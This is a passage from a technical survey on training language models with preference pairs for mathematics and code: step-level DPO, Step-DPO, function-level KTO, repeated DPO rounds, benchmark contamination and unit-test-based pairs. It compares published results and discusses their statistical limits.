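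The two solutions in these pairs usually don't share a beginning, so DPO still penalizes the sound early steps of the wrong one. The cut removes only the steps after the fault. In solution C, it would remove "80 ÷ 16 = 5", a valid division that DPO would otherwise make less likely. The five-continuation test is also lenient, since a step with a continuation rate of 0.1 passes it 41% of the time. When such a step passes, the cut comes too late.

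Models trained on these pairs did as well as fine-tuning alone would with about eight times as many synthetic problems. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions was equivalent to doubling the number of problems. Neither comparison accounts for compute, and the search for faults takes 8 × 6 × 5 = 240 continuations per problem if each solution has six steps.

The gain in accuracy is also smaller than "eight-fold" suggests. Setlur and colleagues estimate that the error rate after fine-tuning falls in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of synthetic problems. By these formulas, eight times the data reduces errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. A model that failed 60% of MATH problems would then fail 54%.

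The choice of wrong solutions mattered a great deal. Random pairs of whole solutions gave no improvement over the fine-tuned model, even after the researchers tuned $\beta$, and results got worse as they added problems. Pairing the solutions whose texts differed most helped a little. Random pairing worked well for Tu and colleagues' 7B Qwen model, so it doesn't always fail, but it seems unreliable.

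Another experiment tested whether DPO with located errors can correct a model trained on flawed reasoning. The researchers inserted misleading steps into correct solutions without changing the final answers. Fine-tuning on these solutions made the model worse, and DPO with located errors then improved accuracy by more than 6%. The researchers also cut correct solutions at their weakest steps and used the fragments as extra rejected examples, which lowered the error rate on MATH at every data size.

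Setlur and colleagues support the method with a theorem. If the two sides of each pair share a beginning and the preferences follow the steps' advantages, the best policy under DPO multiplies the reference model's probability of each step by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the advantage, and then rescales. This is the reweighting formula from the derivation of DPO, with a step's advantage in place of a solution's reward. At $\beta=0.3$, the faulty step 4 in the table would keep 11% of its probability before rescaling, and step 3 would keep 85%. The pairs in the main experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem explains the idea better than it explains the results. *GPO* (2025) gives a similar theorem and reports that focusing DPO on critical steps beat plain DPO on all seven scores in its comparison, by 1 to 7 points.

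Continuation rates are informative only if the policy still fails after a bad step. In a toy task, a small model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph, where the only hard choice was the first move from the centre. DPO with located errors sharply reduced test errors when it started from a model with little fine-tuning, but did no better than further fine-tuning when the model had already memorised the training graphs. The memorised moves nearly always led to success in training, so the rates no longer showed which choice was hard.

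### Asking a stronger model to find the error

Lai and colleagues published Step-DPO six days after that paper, in June 2024. In their method, GPT-4 or a person reads a wrong solution to find the first faulty step. The model then continues from the steps before it, and the first step of a continuation that reaches the right final answer becomes the chosen step. GPT-4 or a person can also remove chosen steps that turn out to be wrong. Each pair contrasts only the chosen step and the faulty one after a shared beginning, as in the remainder problem.

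With 5,000 training examples, Step-DPO raised Qwen2-7B's accuracy on MATH from 54.8% to 55.8%, while DPO on whole solutions raised it to 55.0%. Qwen2-72B's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 64.1% with Step-DPO and to 62.5% with DPO. The test set has 5,000 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The 0.8-point gap between the methods on the smaller model could be chance, but the 1.6-point gap on the larger one is more convincing. When GPT-4 wrote the corrected steps, the 7B model reached only 55.1%. Lai and colleagues take this as evidence for using the model's own steps, but the 0.7-point difference is again small.

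Later methods try to do without GPT-4. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) trains a process reward model and uses its scores for every step, not just the first wrong one. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also takes its step labels from a process reward model, basing them on at least eight continuations per step. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), tree search has become a common way to estimate the value of steps. Another survey, *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes Step-Controlled DPO, which generates errors from a step chosen in advance, so their location is known.

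### Testing each function of a program

Parts of a program are easier to check than parts of a derivation, because a function can have its own tests. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, use such tests in a method called STEP-KTODER. It prepares training data from TACO and APPS as follows:

1. *Split.* A 32B coding model rewrites each reference program as several functions. Only rewrites that pass the original tests stay in the data.
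2. *Write tests.* The same model writes tests for each function. A test must pass on the reference version and depend on the function's output.
3. *Sample.* The model being trained receives the program with empty function bodies and fills them in, eight times per problem.
4. *Label.* The original test suite marks the whole program. Each function also goes into the reference program in place of its counterpart and runs against its own tests, so faults elsewhere don't affect its label.

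Training uses KTO, with one loss for the whole program and a second that applies the same formula to the tokens of each function. If a program fails because of one bad function, the first loss lowers the probability of the whole program, while the second raises the probability of the good functions.

To check the tests, Nechnech and colleagues planted 27,958 small faults in the reference functions, such as reversed comparisons or changed constants. The tests caught 92.6% of them, but a model's own mistakes may be harder to catch. Some tests were also very weak. For one problem about matching shoes, the only test left used an empty input, so both functions in a wrong program passed.

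A repair experiment gives better evidence that the labels mark the real faults. Replacing the functions labelled wrong with the reference versions made 74.9% of failing programs pass the original tests. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions labelled right repaired 1.2%.

A language model was a poor substitute for running the tests. GPT-5.4 mini's labels matched the test results for 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones. Training on these labels gave a lower score on BigCodeBench Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, than training with KTO without function labels.

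The next table compares STEP-KTODER with methods that label whole programs and with Target-DPO, which concentrates the DPO loss on the regions of code that changed during debugging. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved on BigCodeBench Hard, then on LiveCodeBench.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.4 / 5.2 | 10.1 / 10.0 | 10.8 / 12.7 |
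| DPO | 5.4 / 5.6 | 11.5 / 11.2 | 11.5 / 12.7 |
| Target-DPO | 6.8 / 1.9 | 10.8 / 11.2 | 10.8 / 11.2 |
| KTO | 6.1 / 5.2 | 11.5 / 11.6 | 12.2 / 12.7 |
| STEP-KTODER | 6.8 / 5.6 | 12.8 / 12.7 | 12.8 / 13.1 |

STEP-KTODER has the best score or ties for best in every column, but its leads are small. BigCodeBench Hard has 148 problems, so the 3B model's 1.3-point lead over KTO amounts to two problems. The lead appeared with all three training seeds, averaging 1.5 points on BigCodeBench Hard and 1.4 on LiveCodeBench. On the five easier benchmarks, the two methods' averages differed by at most 0.2 points.

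Much of the benefit came from cases where the two kinds of label disagreed. In a scheduling problem, for example, a program passed the original test suite even though one of its functions had a bug, which that function's own tests exposed. When the researchers ignored function labels that conflicted with the whole program's label, the 3B model's score on BigCodeBench Hard fell to 11.5%, the same as KTO's. Using function labels alone gave 10.0%. The method may therefore help partly because it adds tests, and not only because it shows where the fault is.

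### Is locating the error worth the cost?

Preparing the data for the 3B model took Nechnech and colleagues about 78 GPU-hours. Splitting the programs and writing tests took 67 of these, and that work can be reused for other models. The method is also limited to programs that divide neatly into functions. More than half of the eligible TACO problems were dropped because the rewritten program failed the original tests, and the hardest competition problems never entered the data.

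In mathematics, continuations have to be sampled again whenever the policy changes much, because the rates describe what the current policy can do. Extracting more information from whole solutions takes less compute. *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) merges several correct solutions into a short one that keeps the decisive steps they share, then uses DPO to train the model to prefer it to the originals. A 0.6B Qwen model improved from 63.6% to 69.2% on MATH-500. However, the chosen solution is normally the shorter one, so the model may have learned brevity as well as which steps matter. The paper does not compare this method with step-level pairs.

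Oh and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 10,000 step-level pairs that Lai and colleagues released, using the same methods they had applied to whole solutions. These methods include FPA, which weights each solution by an estimate of the future policy. The table gives average accuracy (%) on the same seven mathematics benchmarks as before. Before this training, the model scored 38.8%.

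| Method | Whole solutions | Step-level pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Off-RL | 46.3 | 44.8 |
| FPA | 51.8 | 47.3 |

All three methods did better with whole solutions than with step-level pairs. Locating errors could still be useful, since the two datasets differ in other ways. The whole solutions came from Qwen3-4B-Base itself, while the step-level pairs came from other models, and the datasets also differ in size and in their problems. FPA beat DPO by 3.1 points on the step-level pairs, which suggests that right and wrong steps still interfere with each other after the shared beginning is removed. Better weighting therefore seems useful with either kind of data, and it needs no extra continuations.

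It is unclear how a developer should use a fixed sampling budget. Locating the faults in eight wrong solutions takes 240 continuations, and the same number of samples could instead provide eight whole solutions to each of 30 more problems. Setlur and colleagues held the number of problems fixed and let the amount of sampling vary, so we can't tell from their eight-fold figure which use is better.

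## Repeated rounds of pairing and training on mathematics

The pairs gradually go out of date during a round of DPO, because the model stops making some of the mistakes they contain and begins to solve problems that were too hard to yield a pair. Developers therefore often sample new solutions from the trained model and repeat the procedure. On mathematics, the first few rounds usually bring most of the gain, and the size of the gain depends heavily on the starting model.

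### How one round leads to the next

Call the starting model $M_0$ and the model after $t$ rounds $M_t$. In the loop that Pang and colleagues used, $M_t$ has three jobs in the next round:

1. It writes the solutions, which the checker's verdicts turn into preference pairs.
2. It supplies the initial weights for training on those pairs.
3. A frozen copy of it serves as the reference model in the DPO loss.

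The result is $M_{t+1}$, and the loop begins again with new pairs. *STaR*, by contrast, restarted from the original model in every round.

Since the reference model changes, the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. The formula for the ideal policy shows the effect. If every round reached its ideal policy, each would multiply the previous model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescale them, so after $T$ rounds

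$$M_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;M_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

This is also the ideal policy for a single round with $\beta/T$ in place of $\beta$, so in theory a smaller $\beta$ could achieve everything that repetition does. In practice, training falls far short of the ideal policy, and the practical reason for more rounds is that the new pairs contain the model's current mistakes.

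### Four rounds with Llama-2-70B-chat

Pang and colleagues used only the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions per problem, and they formed 10 pairs from these, for 55,000–60,000 pairs in all. They trained on these pairs with the DPO loss plus the NLL term for at most 5,000 steps of 16 pairs each. They set aside 1,000 training problems to decide when to stop, then retrained with those problems included.

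They also ran three rounds on MATH and three on ARC, where they sampled 30 solutions and formed up to 20 pairs per question. The table gives test accuracy (%).

| Test set | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| MATH | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | – |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | – |

Fine-tuning on GSM8K's human-written solutions reached 63.5%, and one round of *STaR* reached 65.2%, so the first round of DPO was well ahead of both. On MATH, fine-tuning on the chosen solutions reached 16.8%, and the first round of DPO was only 0.9 points better. Pang and colleagues ran the fine-tuning baselines for one round only, so their final scores don't show how repeated DPO compares with repeated fine-tuning.

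Rao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts*, make that comparison for a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which its developers had specialised for mathematics. It averaged 40.4% on eight benchmarks before training, 47.1% after repeated rejection sampling fine-tuning and 52.0% after repeated DPO. The rejected solutions therefore seem to remain useful over several rounds.

Pang and colleagues also tested majority voting, in which the model writes 32 solutions and submits the most common answer. With voting, the starting model scored 70.7% on GSM8K and the fourth-round model scored 88.7%. A single solution from the fourth-round model scored 81.6%. If training had only taught the model to always give the starting model's most common answer, that score would have been about 70.7%, so training must also have changed which answers were most common.

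#### Would more pairs have done as well?

Two rounds use twice as many pairs as one, so Pang and colleagues tested whether the extra pairs explain the improvement. Their run with twice as many pairs per problem, described earlier, reached 74.8% in one round, 3.2 points below the 78.0% reached after two rounds. Doubling the data for *STaR* also helped a little, from 65.2% to 66.9%.

The control supports updating the model between rounds, but the two runs also differed in other ways. The second round used a new reference model and another 30 solutions per problem, whereas the run with doubled pairs apparently reused the original 30. The step limit may also matter, because 5,000 steps at 16 pairs a step cover 80,000 pairs. If the same limit applied, the run with doubled pairs did not train on all of them. A fairer control would draw 60 solutions per problem from the starting model and train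 for twice as long.

Later work also found that adding more pairs in a single round can stop helping. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on between 5,000 and 40,000 pairs. Accuracy improved clearly up to 20,000 pairs and then levelled off, and on two of the test sets it fell at 40,000. But a language model had labelled the solutions, so labelling errors may have contributed.

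### Six rounds on 8,000 problems

Tu and colleagues applied repeated rounds of DPO to the smaller Qwen models that researchers were training with online reinforcement learning in early 2025. In the earlier comparison of pairing rules, one round with answer labels added 6.3 points to Qwen2.5-7B's average but only 0.3 to Llama-3.1-8B's, and choosing pairs with reward models worked little better. Filtering pairs by labels from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 brought the Qwen model to 63.2%, only slightly above the 63.0% it reached with answer labels.

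Tu and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 62.7% after one round to 65.8% after three. They used a process reward model to choose the pairs and retrained it each round on DeepSeek-V3's labels.

For their main experiment, they dropped the reward model and used only the answer checker. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used 8,000 MATH problems from the three hardest levels. The resulting model, DPO-VP (for "verifiable pairs"), averaged 48.2% on five benchmarks, up from 32.0%. Progress nearly stopped after the third round, so they raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 for rounds 4 and 5 and to 1.2 after that. They also continued at 0.7 for comparison.

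| Sampling temperature | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.7 | 44.5 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 46.2 | 45.5 |
| Rising | 44.5 | 44.7 | 46.5 | 48.2 | 47.6 |

The higher temperature added about two points from round 5 onwards. The published model is from round 6, which scored highest on these same benchmarks, so its score is probably slightly too high.

#### The comparison with online training

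Tu and colleagues concluded that DPO-VP matched models trained by online reinforcement learning. They cite averages of 48.8% for SimpleRL-Zero, which its developers trained with PPO, and 47.7% for PURE-VR, another model trained online with a checker. Both started from the same model and used 8,000 MATH problems.

Tu and colleagues copied the 48.8% from the SimpleRL developers' report but reproduced the PURE-VR score themselves. When they evaluated SimpleRL-Zero with their own set-up, it averaged 46.9%. They also copied a score of 47.0% for a model from Online-DPO-R1, another project that used repeated DPO. The next table contains only scores from their own evaluation, including those of SimpleRL-Zoo, a later release by the SimpleRL developers. The average also covers Minerva Math and AIME 2024.

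| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.8 | 25.6 | 37.5 | 32.0 |
| DPO-VP | 74.8 | 36.9 | 67.5 | 48.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 78.0 | 36.6 | 60.0 | 46.9 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 80.4 | 38.8 | 57.5 | 48.7 |
| PURE-VR | 79.8 | 41.9 | 60.0 | 47.7 |

The averages are too close to rank the models. AMC 2023, a set of American competition problems, has only 40 questions, so one more right answer adds half a point to the average. AIME 2024 has 30, so one more right answer adds 0.7 points. DPO-VP's high average comes largely from AMC, where it solved 27 problems and the three online models each solved 23 or 24. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, it trailed them by 3.2 to 5.6 points. The results show that repeated DPO can come close to online training, but they don't establish that the two are equal.

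DPO-VP took less compute to train. Each round took 2–2.5 hours of sampling and an hour of training on four A800 GPUs, so the whole run took about a day. On a single GPU it would take two or three days. SimpleRL-Zero used 32 faster H100 GPUs for a day and a half, which is 48 GPU-days compared with 4 for DPO-VP. But PURE-VR, an efficient online run, used eight A100s for one day, only about twice as many GPU-days as DPO-VP.

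Tu and colleagues found that phrases such as "Let's re-evaluate" became more common over the six rounds, but this was not a new style of reasoning because the base model already used such phrases. The model also improved on programming, from 5.1% to 17.3% on LiveCodeBench, without training on any programming problems. Both observations fit their view that DPO strengthened abilities the model already had.

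### Why the gains level off

In Pang and colleagues' experiment, the four rounds on GSM8K added 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. The test set has 1,319 problems, so the last gain is about seven more problems solved. Online training can also level off. In the reinforcement learning loop described in *EvoCoT* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 51.2% to 53.5% and then fell to 52.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B declined after its first round.

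#### Running out of useful problems

As a model improves, it runs short of problems that it still gets wrong. Pang and colleagues therefore collected fewer pairs on ARC in each round: about 20,000 in the first, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, even though they raised the temperature in the third. Problems that the model never solves can't replace the ones it has learned to solve. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) gives this shortage as one reason why repeated DPO stalls. Accuracy kept improving in its experiments when NuminaMath was split into five parts and each round used a new one.

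In *DIAG*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten rounds and tracked the share of problems that yielded a pair. With fixed collections of problems, the share gradually fell to about 55%. Their own method uses only problems that the model sometimes solves. It gives one of the model's wrong solutions to a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, and asks for a new problem that tests the same misunderstanding. With this method, the share rose from 59% to 83%.

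Over seven rounds of 3,000 problems in the main experiment, this method raised the model's average on eight benchmarks from 48.4% to 52.8%. Using NuminaMath problems instead gave 49.7%, and using problems that the large model had written in advance gave 50.9%. The tailored problems yielded more pairs, and they also gave better results with about 8,000 pairs from each source, averaging 50.7% against 49.0% for NuminaMath. But the large model supplies the recorded answers as well as the problems, so the smaller model no longer learns only from its own attempts and an existing answer key.

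A shortage of pairs explains the plateau on ARC better than the plateau on harder collections. If 55% of NuminaMath problems still yield a pair after ten rounds, many pairs remain for training.

#### Solutions become more alike

Repeated training also makes a model's solutions less varied. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) measured variety in the wording, meaning and equations of solutions over several rounds. Variety fell among both right and wrong solutions, whether the model was trained by repeated fine-tuning or repeated DPO, though DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning. Near-copies add little to the training data, and a problem stops producing pairs if the model settles on one wrong answer. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that this happened in models that judged their own solutions, which typically stopped improving after two or three rounds.

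When Tu and colleagues raised the temperature but kept the same problems and checker, their model plateaued about two points higher. This suggests that lack of variety was part of what had limited it.

#### Harder problems bring worse pairs

A developer could respond to the shortage by sampling more solutions, but the additional pairs may be less reliable. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for four rounds with different numbers of samples per problem. Its average score on five benchmarks started at 17.9%. With 16 samples, it rose to 21.5% after one round but fell to 20.7% by the fourth. With two samples, it finished at 21.7% after training on about a third as many pairs.

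They asked people to re-examine solutions that the checker had accepted. Among problems that gave a pair after two attempts, 28% of the accepted solutions were false positives, compared with 49% among problems that needed five to eight attempts. Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong final answer, so the reviewers were presumably counting right answers reached by faulty reasoning. The increase is consistent with the earlier calculation of false accepts on rarely solved problems.

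More samples aren't always harmful. When every run used 5,000 pairs, the averages for two, four, eight and 16 samples were within 0.1 points of one another. On Qwen3-4B, a stronger model, 16 samples gave the best result, 57.8% compared with 56.7% for two.

Mislabelled pairs can also do more damage in later rounds. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the recorded answer with 0 for 20% of the problems. With two samples per problem, Llama's accuracy fell from 20.0% after the first round to 12.7% after the fourth. With 16 samples it fell only from 19.5% to 19.1%, even though the model produced solutions matching the false answers far more often than with two samples. This may be because the 16-sample run also had many more correctly labelled pairs.

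They proposed PACE as an alternative to heavy sampling. It draws two solutions. If both are wrong, PACE gives the model one of them along with the correct answer, and the model writes a correction, which becomes the chosen solution. To filter out reasoning invented to fit the answer, PACE removes the final answer and checks that the model can recover it from the remaining steps. Llama's average rose from 19.8% after the first round to 22.2% after the fourth, with about a fifth of the processing time of the 16-sample run. PACE led ordinary pairs from two samples by only half a point.

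### Why the starting model matters

In *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts*, Rao and colleagues ran the same plain version of repeated DPO on four models. Each of the eight rounds used 20,000 problems drawn at random from NuminaMath, with eight solutions and one random pair per problem. The table gives average accuracy (%) on eight benchmarks, with the final scores averaged over three seeds.

| Starting model | Before | After eight rounds | Gain |
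|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 26.9 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.4 | 52.0 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned first | 53.1 | 55.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 58.4 | 4.5 |

The third model had already been fine-tuned on 15,000 solutions from QwQ, a reasoning model. This fine-tuning alone raised its score above what the unmodified version reached after eight rounds of DPO, and left less for DPO to improve. *Mining or Synthesis?* explains its small improvements on Qwen3 similarly, suggesting that models that have already had extensive reinforcement learning may have little left to gain.

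Llama's result needs another explanation, since its scores left plenty of room for improvement. Its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 76.9% on GSM8K and from 29.0% to 35.8% on MATH, but its average rose less because it made almost no progress on the competition problems. Pang and colleagues' large gains on GSM8K with Llama-2-70B-chat also show that the method can work on Llama models when the problems are not too hard for them.

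#### Solutions the model can already find

*Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of a model's $k$ solutions is right. Tu and colleagues measured it for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 before and after one round of training with answer labels. The accuracy of the model's single most likely solution rose from 64.2% to 74.2%, but its pass@8 barely changed, from 87.8% to 87.6%. Training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve in eight attempts, without increasing the number of such problems.

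*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) explains a similar pattern in online training. For a problem with solve rate $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p=0.1$, at least one of 32 attempts succeeds 97% of the time, so further training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@32. But it can still make the solutions more alike, which may hurt performance on other problems. According to the paper, a flat or falling overall pass@k doesn't rule out new abilities, since losses on some problems may hide gains on others.

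However, a model that can sample correct solutions does not always improve with this training. Llama-3.1-8B had a pass@8 of 48.2% on MATH-500, more than twice the 21.6% accuracy of its most likely solution, but that accuracy fell to 20.0% after the same training. Tu and colleagues suggest that DPO reinforces checking and backtracking, which Qwen2.5 already does and Llama 3.1 does not, but they did not test this explanation directly.

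Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) instead applies online reinforcement learning to versions of one model, OLMo-2, saved at different points in its original training. On synthetic grade-school problems, early versions barely improved even with correct rewards, but later versions did improve. Some versions from *mid-training*, a late stage that typically uses more carefully selected text, reached high accuracy even with random rewards. How much a model can gain from reinforcement learning therefore depends strongly on what it has already learned, and the same is probably true of DPO.

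#### Format and familiar test problems

Some of the large gains on Qwen models may have little to do with better mathematics. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same eight benchmarks as *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts*. Before training, they measured an average of 48.4%, while *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts* reported 40.4%. On GSM8K, the starting scores were 84.2% and 66.7%, respectively. After repeated DPO on NuminaMath, the averages were much closer, at 49.7% for Chen and colleagues and 52.0% for *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts*. The studies used different amounts of data, but much of the latter's 11.6-point gain in the table could come from the model learning to answer in a form that suited the evaluation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes that prompt formatting can substantially shift Qwen-Math's starting score.

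Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improves under rewards that carry no information. In an online reinforcement learning experiment summarised by Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

One explanation is that the model had seen the older test problems before, which may also explain Qwen's tolerance of wrong rewards. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that training on uninformative rewards leads the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

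Gupta and Joshi describe two competing explanations. The first is that the limit PPO and GRPO place on each update might amplify a habit the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. The second is that strong models of any family might improve under random rewards, and some research reports gains on models other than Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* adds that researchers have found contamination only in evaluation sets such as MATH-500, and argues that its own training problems were new to the model. Memorised training problems are therefore an unlikely cause of its results, but MATH-500 is still not a fair test because it is contaminated.

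These experiments all used online reinforcement learning, and random labels may affect DPO differently. Tu and colleagues reversed a random share of the pairs in one round of DPO on Qwen2.5-7B and measured accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500. Reversing a small share did little harm, but accuracy dropped substantially as the share grew, so it mattered which answer in a pair was marked as preferred. They ran no such control in their six-round experiment, and they measured progress partly on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, which both predate the model. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the 16-point gain came from the checker.

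## Preference pairs from unit tests for code

Unlike a mathematical answer, which is either right or wrong, a program can pass four tests out of five. A developer can therefore rank programs by how many tests they pass, and can also rank correct programs by how fast they run. But good tests are scarce, so several methods have a model write the tests as well as the programs.

### Programs that pass some of the tests

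Suppose the task is to return the median of a list, which is the middle number after sorting, or the average of the two middle numbers if the list has an even length. Program P does this correctly. Program Q sorts the list but returns the higher of the two middle numbers when the length is even. Program R omits the sorting step.

| Input | Expected | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5] | 5 | pass | pass | pass |
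| [1, 2, 3] | 2 | pass | pass | pass |
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | pass | pass | fail |
| [9, 7, 8] | 8 | pass | pass | fail |
| [4, 1, 3, 2] | 2.5 | pass | fail | fail |
| Tests passed | | 5 | 4 | 2 |

An *all-tests rule* accepts only P, which gives the pairs P–Q and P–R, with the chosen program written first. A *pass-rate rule* prefers whichever program passes more tests, which adds Q–R. The extra pair matters most on hard problems. If the model never writes P, the all-tests rule gives no pairs, while Q–R can still teach the model to sort. The drawback is that the chosen program in Q–R is wrong.

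Pass rates also depend on the mix of tests. If the correct output is false in four of the five tests for a prime-number function, a program that always returns false passes 80% of them, while a nearly correct program with a missing import passes none.

Online reinforcement learning can turn partial success into a graded reward. One common rule, which *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* criticises as too coarse, gives +1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing any test, −0.6 for a crash and −1 for code that doesn't compile. Q and R would both get −0.3. DPO needs only a ranking, so the developer doesn't have to decide how much worse a crash is than a wrong output. The paper also argues that DPO learns finer distinctions by itself, and gives two examples in which the trained model scores one wrong program above another, but two examples are weak evidence that such scores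 track quality.

### Quick programs against slow ones

Gee, Gritta and colleagues (2024) built pairs for both correctness and speed in *Code-Optimise*. They sampled 100 programs for each of 384 MBPP training problems and ran each program 50 times, repeating the measurement if the timings varied too much. They kept problems with at least two passing programs and one failing program, which left 183 problems for StarCoder-1B, the weakest of their four models, and 261 for CodeLlama-13B, the strongest. From these problems they formed passed–failed pairs and quick–slow pairs, in which both programs pass.

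One problem is to check whether a list contains duplicates. The untrained model compared every element with every later one, which takes time proportional to the square of the list's length. After training on pairs of quick and slow solutions, the model wrote a single line that compares the list's length with its number of distinct elements.

The next table gives results on the MBPP test set: accuracy (%), median running time (microseconds) and median program length (characters).

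| Training | StarCoder-1B: accuracy | Time | Length | CodeLlama-13B: accuracy | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 114 | 155 | 23.7 | 118 | 223 |
| Fine-tuning on the fastest quarter | 17.9 | 105 | 238 | 28.8 | 113 | 348 |
| DPO, passed–failed | 16.9 | 118 | 181 | 34.1 | 110 | 126 |
| DPO, quick–slow | 17.1 | 109 | 144 | 33.5 | 110 | 116 |
| DPO, both kinds | 16.9 | 104 | 152 | 32.8 | 111 | 122 |

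Quick–slow pairs improved accuracy almost as much as passed–failed pairs, even though they contain no failing programs. On HumanEval, which the models did not train on, passed–failed pairs were ahead by only 0.1 to 1.9 points. Pairs of two correct solutions also helped in Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiment. Part of the gain in code may come from models learning to stop in the right place, which lets them pass more tests without being any better at programming. Gee and colleagues' models were base models, which tend to keep writing after the function ends, and they noticed that DPO removed stray comments, test calls and other extras. CodeLlama-13B's programs shrank by nearly half.

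Training on passed–failed pairs may have changed more than tidiness, though. On HumanEval, it raised the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts by 1.2 to 9.1 percentage points, whereas in Tu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the share solved at least once in eight attempts stayed flat.

The speed gains were small and inconsistent. Averaged over the four models, the best pairs cut running time by about 6% on MBPP and 3% on HumanEval. But every kind of pair made CodeLlama-7B 3–4% slower on MBPP, and training on both kinds made StarCoder-1B 54% slower on HumanEval. The medians cover only problems that every version of a model solved, about 50 for StarCoder-1B on HumanEval, so a few programs can change them a lot. *SkelDPO* (2026), a later method, also times each program over 50 runs but concentrates the DPO loss on the code fragments that most affect performance.

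### A model's own programs or another model's

*Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* used the simplest method, sampling eight programs per problem and drawing one passing and one failing program at random. This gave roughly 3,000 pairs per model. To test whether it matters which model wrote the programs, the researchers also trained each of two models on the other's pairs. The table gives accuracy (%) on MBPP+ and HumanEval+, versions of MBPP and HumanEval with dozens of times more tests.

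| Training | CodeQwen1.5-7B: MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B: MBPP+ | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 77.4 | 65.1 | 70.7 |
| Fine-tuning on passing programs | 66.7 | 73.8 | 63.5 | 70.1 |
| DPO on its own pairs | 68.8 | 82.9 | 67.7 | 73.2 |
| DPO on the other model's pairs | 68.3 | 79.9 | 64.0 | 69.5 |

Both models did best when trained on their own pairs, and training on CodeQwen's pairs left DeepSeek-Coder slightly worse than it started. The gaps are modest, amounting to five or six of the 164 problems on HumanEval+. Swapping pairs also changes the set of problems as well as the model that wrote the programs, because each model's pairs cover only the problems it sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

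Fine-tuning on the passing programs lowered scores in nine of twelve comparisons (three models on four benchmarks), left two unchanged and raised one, although the paper describes it as an improvement. All three models were instruction-tuned, so they presumably had little left to learn from imitating their own correct programs. They benefited instead from training that contrasted correct programs with incorrect ones.

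### Letting programs and tests vouch for each other

A model can write tests for a problem that has none, but the tests may be wrong too. To deal with this, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, had a model write many programs and many tests, grouped the programs that passed exactly the same tests, and scored each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they passed. Submitting a program from the highest-scoring group raised the accuracy of the strongest Codex model on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%, without any training. The method assumes that wrong programs seldom agree with one another.

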